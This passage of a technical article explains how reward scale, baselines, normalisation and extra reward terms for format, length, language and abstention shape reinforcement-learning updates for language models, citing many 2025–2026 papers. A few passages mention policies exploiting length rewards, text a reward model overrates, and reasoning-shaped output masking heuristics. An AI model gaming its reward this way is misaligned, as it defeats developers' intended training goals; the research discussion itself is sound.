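Without a baseline, a 0/1 reward produces no update from wrong attempts, while a −1/+1 reward makes them less likely. The −1/+1 reward is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the 0/1 reward and doubling the result. On fresh samples, the average update has the same direction under both rewards, because a constant baseline affects only the noise, as *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains.

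The noise depends on how far that fixed baseline is from the success probability p. If the log-probability gradients of all attempts have about the same length, the average squared size of one attempt's contribution is proportional to the average of (r − b)², where r is the reward and b is the baseline. Halving the −1/+1 reward gives it the same average update as the other rewards.

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
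|---|---|---|
| 0/1, no baseline | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| −1/+1, no baseline, halved | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0/1 with p as baseline | 0.09 | 0.09 |

On hard prompts, the 0/1 reward works nearly as well without a baseline as with one, and the −1/+1 reward is noisier. On easy prompts, the −1/+1 reward is much better than the 0/1 reward, but still worse than subtracting p as a baseline.

PPO uses a learned value function as its baseline, and this function must first learn the range of the rewards. If its outputs start near zero, 0/1 rewards initially reinforce correct attempts but have little effect on wrong ones. With −1/+1 rewards, an output of zero corresponds to a 50% chance of success, so early training also discourages wrong attempts. With 0/10 rewards, the value function has to learn outputs ten times as large as with 0/1 rewards, and its squared errors are 100 times as large. If it shares parameters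 with the policy, the gradient from those errors can overwhelm the policy's own gradient. Many PPO programs later standardise the advantages across a batch, which removes differences in their scale but doesn't correct errors in the baseline.

*Tulu 3* used PPO, so its reward of 10 could have affected training in this way. The team chose 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further, so their choice is only weak evidence that 10 works better than 1.

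### Learning only from wrong attempts

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the −1/+1 reward by training one model only on correct attempts, with a reward of +1, and another only on wrong attempts, with a reward of −1. Both models were trained on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts per problem.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its wrong attempts raised pass@k at every k from 1 to 256. Pass@1 was comparable to the results from PPO and GRPO, and pass@256 was generally higher. Training only on correct attempts raised pass@1 but left pass@k below the model's original level for k above 8. With Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode, training on wrong attempts gave a pass@1 of 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while training on correct attempts brought no improvement.

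This is surprising because the two halves have the same average gradient on fresh samples. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong response sum to one, so raising one by a small amount is the same as lowering the other:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = -\nabla_\theta\,(1-p)$$

The difference must come from the limited number of attempts, making several updates on each batch, or details such as averaging over response length.

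Zhu and colleagues explain this by how training changes the probabilities of tokens the policy did not sample. Making a sampled token more likely lowers the probability of every alternative, so the policy can lose rare solutions. When training makes a wrong token less likely instead, the alternatives gain probability, mostly those that were already likely. In their measurements, the policy's entropy, which reflects how varied its word choices are, fell quickly when it was trained only on correct attempts and stayed near its starting level when it was trained only on wrong ones.

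Training with punishment alone relies on the policy already giving reasonable probability to good alternatives. Both models were strong at mathematics before training, so the results don't show that it would work for a weaker model. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping both the rewards for correct answers and the penalties for wrong ones, but giving the penalties more weight. This improved pass@k overall on three mathematics benchmarks compared with PPO and GRPO.

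### Why reused attempts make the baseline matter

Generating attempts is expensive, so developers often use them for many updates, by which time the policy has changed. The baseline then no longer cancels out. Let μ be the older policy that produced the attempts, π the current policy and V a constant baseline. Without any correction for age, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\big]$$

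Le Roux and colleagues show that the part of the objective containing the baseline V equals V times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy π from the old policy μ, plus a constant. A positive baseline therefore pushes the policy away from the old one, and a negative baseline pulls it back.

Without a baseline, the range of the reward matters a great deal. With 0/1 rewards, training imitates the correct attempts, which is stable. With −1/+1 rewards, the objective has no upper limit, because the policy can keep lowering the log-probability of a wrong attempt indefinitely. Fresh sampling prevents this because a very unlikely attempt is rarely sampled again, but in a fixed dataset the same attempt keeps coming up. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K this way, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions were unusable.

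Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where the danger begins. They analysed a simplified policy with one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response. The push on the logit of response y is

$$\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V) \;-\; (V^{\mu}-V)\,\pi(y)$$

where V^μ is the old policy's average reward. If V is below V^μ, the second term acts as a brake that strengthens as y becomes more likely, and the policy settles on a mixture of responses with an average reward at least as high as before. If V equals V^μ, the brake disappears. The response with the largest first term then keeps gaining until it has all the probability, and it need not be the best response, because the term also depends on how often the old policy produced it.

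The usual baseline, the group mean, estimates V^μ, so it puts training right at this threshold. Arnal and colleagues tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B on MATH with −1/+1 rewards and replacing the old policy only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the group mean as baseline collapsed, while seven runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1 were more stable. Lowering the baseline further slowed learning, so they recommend a reduction of about 0.1. A delay of 250 steps is long, and their method used neither PPO's clipping nor a KL penalty, so a run that reuses each batch two or three times is much less likely to collapse.

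The right reduction depends on the reward's range. A reduction of 0.1 is one twentieth of the gap between −1 and +1, so the equivalent is 0.05 for rewards of 0 and 1, and 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 10.

Lowering the baseline also means that groups with identical rewards affect training. If all eight attempts fail, each has an advantage of +0.1, and training slightly reinforces eight wrong answers. This fits the explanation in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) that lowering the baseline amounts to imitating the older policy's responses, right or wrong. Decugis and colleagues describe an alternative, CoRPO, which keeps the baseline at or above a chosen minimum reward so that training never reinforces a failure.

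Le Roux and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the best balance. Their method, TOPR, keeps the full weight on correct attempts but multiplies the weight on a wrong attempt by π(y)/μ(y), up to a maximum of 1. Once the policy has become unlikely to repeat a mistake, the push against it fades. They then varied the baseline c for −1/+1 rewards, which changes the share of the total weight that falls on correct attempts:

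$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c)+(1-p)\,(1+c)}$$

Here p is the share of correct attempts in the data. Using the mean reward as the baseline always gives correct attempts 50% of the total weight. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was highest when they received 10% to 20%, so the best baseline was above the mean, whereas Arnal and colleagues needed one below it. The fading weight probably explains the disagreement. Wrong attempts carry useful information, but an algorithm has to stop lowering their probability at some point, and a lower baseline achieves this by reducing the weight on all of them.

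### The range sets the strength of the KL penalty

A KL penalty has a fixed price β for moving away from the reference model, so the size of the reward determines how much movement is worthwhile. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, start from the known formula for the policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

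Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z(x) and nothing else, so shifts have no effect. If all correct responses earn r₁ and all wrong ones r₀, adding up the probabilities of each kind gives

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\,(r_1-r_0)/\beta}$$

where p is now the reference model's success probability. The penalty allows training to multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(gap/β), where the gap is r₁ − r₀. If p is 0.2, the initial odds are 0.25, and the table gives the optimum for β = 1.

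| Reward | Gap | Odds multiplied by | Success probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| −1 / +1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| Standardised with the initial p | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.75 |
| 0 / 10 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.9998 |

Giving a correct answer a reward of 10 instead of 1, with 0 for an incorrect one, is the same as dividing the KL coefficient β by 10. Two projects that report the same β therefore apply different KL penalties relative to reward unless they also use the same gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers.

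In the standardised row, dividing by √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 makes the gap 2.5. On a prompt with p = 0.05, the gap would be 4.6, and standardising would raise the optimum from 0.13 with 0/1 rewards to 0.84. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this effect. When β is large, the distance between the starting policy and the optimum is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) for raw 0/1 rewards and 1/(2β²) for standardised ones. Standardising therefore loosens the penalty most on very hard and very easy prompts.

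In practice, GRPO recalculates the standard deviation as the policy improves. With large groups and β = 1, a policy starting at p = 0.2 would settle where its gain in log-odds equals 1/√(p(1 − p)), at about 0.68 instead of 0.75. The gap there is smaller than 2.5 because the rewards are more evenly split than at the start.

Mathematics training uses much smaller penalties than these. With 0/1 rewards and the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so the optimum is practically 1 for any problem the model can solve at all. The range then hardly affects the optimum, but it still affects how strongly the penalty restrains the policy during training.

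Matrenok and colleagues vary the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers to improve pass@k. They prove that maximising pass@k with a KL penalty gives the same optimum as ordinary training in which a correct answer receives a reward of k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the success probability at that optimum. For k = 4 and β = 1, that reward is 1.78 on a prompt the reference model solves 5% of the time, 0.92 at 20% and 0.03 at 80%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel these differences between prompts, so a developer using GRPO has to adjust β for each prompt instead.

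The penalty can also make reused attempts safe. Rearranging the formula for π* shows that at the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x)$$

If the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward before it takes the group mean, every advantage is zero at this point, whichever policy generated the attempts. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that without the penalty, a method of this general form can leave the optimal policy unchanged only by reweighting whole responses, which is too noisy to be practical for long responses. Their guarantee for the penalised version requires the old attempts to cover whatever the policy might learn to write. With a lowered baseline, the attempts need to cover only one good policy, which gives a theoretical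 reason for the adjustment that Arnal and colleagues recommend.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model's scores can rank every response correctly and still lie so close together that the policy learns slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two properties. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own attempts are:

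$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Scores of 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 may rank four attempts perfectly, but their variance is tiny. The variance of a 0/1 reward is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's chance of solving the problem, so it is also tiny when the policy almost never succeeds.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

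$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to progress on the true reward as well as on the reward model's score. The proof first uses the fact that a low variance makes the gradient small. It then shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot quickly recover as training proceeds.

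To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO on general requests. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, and they trained five weaker reward models on its rankings. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying a reward by ten raises its variance a hundredfold.

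| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the rewards Razin and colleagues tested, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. It correlated more strongly with an average of the two, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which they had designed to be accurate and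 slow.

Accuracy matters more in longer runs. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate. Training with it produced the largest gain in its own score, but not the largest gain in true reward.

The theorem assumes plain gradient steps, where the size of the reward sets the speed of learning. Adam would largely compensate if the gaps between scores were equally small on every prompt. It can't do so when scores vary widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others, because the prompts with large gaps dominate the combined gradient.

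### When dividing by the spread magnifies noise

GRPO's division seems to solve this problem, because it gives every group the same spread. But it does the same when the differences between scores are mostly error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write a score as the response's true quality plus noise. If the true qualities in a group have variance Var(f) and the noise has variance τ², GRPO divides by roughly

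$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 on one and 0.03 on the other.

| | Quality, no division | Noise, no division | Quality after division | Noise after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts of different quality | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Attempts of similar quality | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

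Division doesn't change the ratio of quality to noise on each prompt, but it gives the less informative prompt more influence, so that its noise counts three times as much as the other prompt's. Without division, the two prompts contribute equal noise, and nearly all the useful signal comes from the prompt where the attempts really differ.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 user requests, using scores from a preference-trained reward model. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The win rate on the creative-writing prompts of ArenaHard, another such test, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics with 0/1 rewards.

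Li and colleagues attribute this to the absence of noise in the mathematical rewards. Another reason is that the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards cannot be tiny when a group contains both 0s and 1s. In such a group of eight attempts, it is at least 0.33, so dividing by it enlarges a difference at most about threefold. The standard deviation of continuous scores can be arbitrarily close to zero, so dividing by it can enlarge a difference much more.

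A large spread in a reward model's scores is therefore useful only if it comes from real differences in quality. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation produces the spread without adding information about quality.

### Bounding scores with a sigmoid

Preference-trained scores have no upper limit, so a policy can keep gaining by finding text that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to compare each attempt with a reference response y_ref to the same prompt and apply a sigmoid:

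$$r'(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of the attempt's score minus the reference response's score is the probability that the attempt would be preferred to the reference. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary zero point that made a plain sigmoid hard to interpret. Because the sigmoid flattens at high values, the policy gains little reward by raising a score that is already far above the reference's.

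The bound also limits how much a reward model can change the policy under a KL penalty. Two rewards can differ by at most 1, so the optimal policy changes the relative odds of two responses by at most a factor of e^(1/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. With unbounded scores, a difference of 8 would change the odds by a factor of e⁸⁰ at the same β.

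Once the policy regularly beats the reference response, all its rewards lie close to 1. Their variance is then low, which, by Razin and colleagues' argument, slows learning. Slower learning is desirable if the high scores are errors, but not if the responses could still improve a great deal. A stronger reference response would spread the rewards out again.

GRPO partly undoes the effect of bounding the reward, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. The sigmoid turns these leads into 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, and without the division no advantage is larger than about 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.007, produces advantages of −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. This restores the updates to full size, although the best attempt gets a smaller push than the +1.34 it would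 get from the raw scores. A developer who wants the sigmoid to slow training at high scores should therefore use an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation.

Matrenok and colleagues use a different bounded reward, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than the attempt. It depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the reward model's scale doesn't change it. The developer estimates it from a fixed sample of responses, and every attempt that scores higher than the whole sample gets a reward of 1. If every attempt in a group gets a 1, the group produces no update, just as when every answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

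## What changes when the reward pays for more than a correct answer?

A model can reach the right answer in a response that switches between languages, runs to the token limit or puts the result where the checker cannot find it. Developers therefore often add terms for format, length or language to the correctness score, and some add a term for how accurately the model states its confidence. Even when these terms make up a small part of the reward, they can have a large effect on the update.

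### Published recipes and their weights

*Magistral* (2025), a report on the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, lists the weight of each part of the reward. An attempt earns 0.1 if its reasoning is inside the required tags and its answer is in a box (or, for programming, in a code block). An attempt that breaks the format earns 0, and the program does not grade it further. A correct answer adds 0.9. Mistral adds another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language, because models in early runs had mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

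The length penalty begins only near the maximum length L, inside a buffer of B tokens. For an attempt y with a length |y| between L − B and L, it is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = -0.1\cdot\frac{|y|-(L-B)}{B}$$

Attempts shorter than L − B tokens lose nothing, and those longer than L tokens lose the full 0.1. If L is 10,000 and B is 2,000, an attempt of 9,000 tokens loses 0.05.

| Attempt | Format | Answer | Language | Length | Total |
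|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one language, short | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Correct, mixed languages, at the limit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, one language, short | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Correct, but without a box | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

Among attempts in the right format, every correct one scores well above every wrong one. Other recipes don't guarantee this. In *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer got the same reward as a long correct one. For programming, they added three scores between 0 and 1: the pass rate, a length score that counted only if the program passed every test, and a score for running without errors. DeepSeek gave format the same weight as correctness when training R1-Zero.

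### Eight wrong attempts, four in the right format

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the right format adds 0.1. On a hard problem, all eight attempts are wrong, but four follow the format. The rewards are four 0.1s and four 0s, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05.

| Group of eight | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, no format bonus | +0.57 and −0.57 | +1 and −1 |
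| None correct, four with a 0.1 bonus | +0.057 and −0.057 | +1 and −1 |

When the only difference in reward within a group is a formatting bonus for four wrong answers, GRPO pushes the policy towards those answers as strongly as it would towards four correct ones. A bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the bonus.

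If one of the four formatted attempts is correct, the bonus works as intended. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.62, the other formatted attempts get −0.21 and the unformatted ones get −0.50. The bonus therefore has the most influence in groups where correctness doesn't distinguish between attempts. By Bay and Yearick's estimate, these would make up 44% of groups of eight on the Big-Math problems.

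The damage from an extra reward depends on how long attempts keep differing, during training, in the quality it rewards. Once every attempt follows the format, a format bonus adds the same amount to each reward and no longer affects how attempts compare. A reward that compares lengths within a group can keep having an effect, because some attempts will usually be shorter than others. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) found that policies exploited such group-based length rewards, with a significant drop in accuracy.

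Mistral avoids most of the problem by subtracting the group's mean and then dividing by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch rather than the group's. If the minibatch's standard deviation is 0.4, the four wrong but correctly formatted attempts each get +0.125 instead of +1.

Leaving out the division can make a small reward term too weak. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. Over five runs, GRPO produced the right format in 76.3% of responses on average, while GRPO without the division produced it in none. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The correctness score, with six times the range, may also have outweighed the format score.

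### What a format bonus can and cannot teach

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) added a format bonus to keep the model writing out its reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, meaning the longest increasing sequence that can be left after deleting entries. When they rewarded only the correct length of the subsequence, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. When they weighted the answer at 0.9 and the format at 0.1, responses stayed close to their original length.

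The model still did not learn to find the subsequence. Both trained versions gave the correct length more consistently than the untrained model but rarely listed the right entries. Alam and Rastogi could predict the lengths the trained models gave from simple features of the list, such as how often the numbers rise. These features explained 87% of the variation in the answers of the model trained with the format bonus and none in the untrained model's answers. The bonus kept the model writing what looked like reasoning, but its answers seem to have come from rules of thumb.

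Rewarding an intermediate step had a worse effect. In a second task, the policy had to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible, and the standard method starts by sorting them by finishing time. Rewarding only correct sorting reduced accuracy to almost zero, because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. The model could recover when Alam and Rastogi switched to rewarding correct answers after 10 updates, but when they switched after 30, it made no progress even on the training problems. Giving equal weight to the sorting, the answer and the full schedule avoided the collapse but did not improve sorting on new problems.

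### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

One remedy is to give the extra reward only to correct attempts. Eight wrong attempts then all get 0, whatever their length, and produce no update. This works for length and style, but an attempt often has to meet a format requirement before its answer can be checked, since the checker uses the box to find the answer.

Liu and colleagues propose a second remedy, which is to normalise each reward separately and add the results. Their method, GDPO, computes

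$$A_i = \sum_{n} w_n\,\frac{r_{n,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_n)}$$

where r_{n,i} is attempt i's score on quality n and w_n is the weight of that quality. It then normalises these sums across the batch. For the eight wrong attempts, correctness contributes nothing and format contributes ±1 times its weight of 0.1, so the advantages before the last step are ±0.1. The weight has to multiply the normalised score. If the developer leaves it inside the reward, the division cancels it and format counts as much as correctness.

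The table shows how the two remedies affected DeepSeek-R1-7B, which Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics with the 4,000-token target. At test time the models could write up to 32,000 tokens.

| Training | AIME, accuracy | AIME, over 4,000 tokens | AMC, accuracy | AMC, over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
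| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% |

Without the condition, training made nearly all responses short and lowered accuracy on AIME, where long reasoning helps most. Only the two remedies together raised accuracy above the untrained model's on both tests. With GRPO, the condition recovered 3.1 points on AIME, but the model also exceeded the limit far more often, so some of the recovery may come from longer reasoning.

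Lowering the weight of the length reward was a poor substitute for the condition. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Under GRPO, we would partly expect this from the example of the eight wrong attempts, since the weight cancels whenever all attempts are equally correct. But changing the weight had almost as little effect under GDPO. Liu and colleagues think this is because brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics. The policy reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 updates, while its correctness score fell.

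Even a conditional length reward can discourage correct answers. If four attempts are correct and short, two are correct and long, and two are wrong, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, the mean reward is 1.25 and GRPO gives the long correct attempts an advantage of −0.30. GDPO with equal weights gives them −0.42 before the batch step. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) prevents this by giving the length bonus only to attempts that have a positive quality advantage and are shorter than the average for such attempts. The bonus can then increase a good attempt's advantage but cannot make it negative.

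### Ranking attempts instead of adding up scores

Adding scores together sets how much each counts relative to the others, such as how many tokens a correct answer is worth. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, POLPO, that avoids setting these relative values. POLPO uses Pareto dominance, which treats one attempt as better than another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more.

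Suppose there are three tests, and one program passes tests 1 and 2, a second passes only test 3, and a third passes only test 1. The first program dominates the third because it passes the same test and one more, but neither can be compared with the second, which passes a test they both fail. A binary reward gives all three programs 0 because none passes every test. A pass-rate reward ranks the first program above the second, even though the second passes a test that the first fails.

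POLPO gives each attempt a score s = β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are its probabilities under the policy and under a fixed reference model. A standard statistical model turns these scores into a probability for every complete ranking of the group. Training then raises the total probability of the rankings that agree with all the known comparisons. In the example there are three such rankings, which differ only in where they place the second program, and their probabilities add up to

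$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}$$

The second program's score cancels out, so the group produces no push on it in either direction.

Yamashita and colleagues first tested this on a small synthetic task in which a policy fills in three branches of a program and 60 inputs serve as tests. In one version, the program must output one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11 and both for multiples of 33. Only one of the 60 inputs, 33, needs both words. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained on pass rates passed 98.1% of the tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly, compared with 99.3% for the policy trained with POLPO. Training on binary rewards did not reach a 90% success rate within 512,000 programs, while POLPO reached it in about 100,000.

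The gains with language models are smaller. The table shows the percentage of problems or prompts where a response passed every check. APPS is a programming benchmark like MBPP, and IFM5 tests whether a response follows up to five instructions at once.

| Training | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | IFM5, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary reward | 41.5% | 66.5% | 23.6% | 56.4% |
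| GRPO, pass rate | 42.5% | 66.6% | 23.3% | 57.1% |
| GDPO | 36.5% | 66.6% | 23.4% | 56.8% |
| POLPO | 44.7% | 67.9% | 25.9% | 61.3% |

POLPO's 4.2-point lead over pass rates on IFM5 is the clearest result, because its three runs there had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. A simpler method that applies the same dominance relation to one pair at a time reached 61.0%, so most of that gain comes from the choice of comparisons. But on MBPP with the smaller model, the pairwise method scored 39.7%, below GRPO.

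GDPO had no advantage over GRPO in these experiments, and did 6 points worse than pass rates in the first column. Each unit test was a separate reward here, whereas Liu and colleagues combined only two or three rewards. Normalising each test separately gives extra weight to tests that nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, which may not suit problems where a solution must pass every test.

Pareto ranking still rewards formatting in the example where all eight attempts are wrong. With correctness and format as the two checks, the four formatted attempts dominate the other four, so training reinforces the formatting. The method also cannot rank a correct but badly formatted answer against a wrong but well-formatted one, although most developers would prefer the correct answer. It suits requirements that must all hold. When some requirements matter more than others, a developer could write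 a different comparison rule that puts correctness first, as POLPO allows. A group in which no attempt dominates another gives no training signal.

### Keeping a reward model inside bands

The extra term can also be a reward model's opinion of the whole response. This promises a signal when a checker rejects every attempt, but simply adding the two scores can let an overrated wrong answer beat a correct one. Tao and colleagues prevent this in a method called HERO. The checker's verdict places an attempt in one of two narrow bands, and the reward model only decides where in the band it falls:

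$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, m, & \text{checker rejects} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, m, & \text{checker accepts} \end{cases}$$

Here m is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 separately for accepted and rejected attempts. With α and β at 0.05, rejected attempts get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. If the reward model scores three rejected attempts at −2, 4 and 6, their rewards are −0.05, 0.025 and 0.05. If it scores two accepted attempts at 5 and 8, their rewards are 0.95 and 1.05. The rejected attempt that scored 6 therefore gets a much lower reward than the accepted one that scored 5.

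Tao and colleagues used bands of 0.05 for easily checked problems and 0.1 for the rest. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time, with AceMath-7B as the reward model. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of hard-to-check problems, where GPT-4o judged each final answer against the reference answer.

| Training problems | Checker alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
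| Easy to check | 57.1% | 54.6% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 58.9% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

HERO leads in every row, but it beats the checker by only 2.3 points on the problems that motivated it. Its lead in the first row shrinks from 9.2 points to 3.8 when compared with a stronger alternative, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used as a judge, which scored 62.5%. With another base model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO led the checker by 2.3 points after training on easily checked problems and by 6.8 after training on hard ones.

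The bands seem to matter. Plain weighted sums of the two scores reached at most 61.4%, while HERO reached 73.2%. The 73.2% matches HERO's result on HardVerify-Math alone. If both figures come from that benchmark, the best plain sum was only 0.4 points above the checker's 61.0%. A 72-billion-parameter reward model did not consistently improve on the 7-billion-parameter one.

The bands offer less protection under GRPO than their width suggests. When the checker rejects every attempt, all the rewards lie in the lower band, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the effect of the band's width. The advantages are then the same as if the reward model alone had supplied the rewards, whatever the value of α. Much of the benefit may also come from these cases, since some of the rejected attempts are correct and the reward model can score them higher. In an ablation, grading the rejected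 attempts raised accuracy on hard-to-check problems from 62.2% to 68.4%.

HERO also multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues report that this added 1.2 points on easily checked tests and 3.8 on hard-to-check ones. As the formula is written, GRPO would cancel the weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. The weight can therefore have an effect only if the code applies it to the advantages or skips that division.

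### When a guess costs nothing

A 0/1 reward treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike, since both earn 0. A guess that has a probability p of being correct earns p on average, so it never does worse than abstaining. If wrong answers cost c, a guess earns an average of p − (1 − p)c, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile when the probability of being correct, p, is above 0.5. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 0.75, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.9. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each of several penalties. Each model has only one threshold, so a developer who wants a more cautious model has to train again.

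*TIAR* (2026) criticises the fixed threshold of 0.5 and varies the reward for abstaining instead. Abstaining earns 1 if every attempt at a question fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. If the reward is linear between these points, it equals 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, while answering earns 2p − 1 on average. The two are equal at p = 0.5, so the threshold does not change, but the difference in reward between the right choice and the wrong one doubles.

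Penalties for wrong answers can also stop a policy from learning. Suppose six of eight attempts are wrong and two abstain, with rewards of −1 and 0. GRPO gives the abstentions an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, the same values it gives two correct attempts and six wrong ones under a 0/1 reward. Early in training, when correct answers are rare, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. *KARL* (2026) reports that these groups push the policy into abstaining before it has found correct answers. Once every attempt abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse theoretically but notes that some projects have used such rewards successfully.

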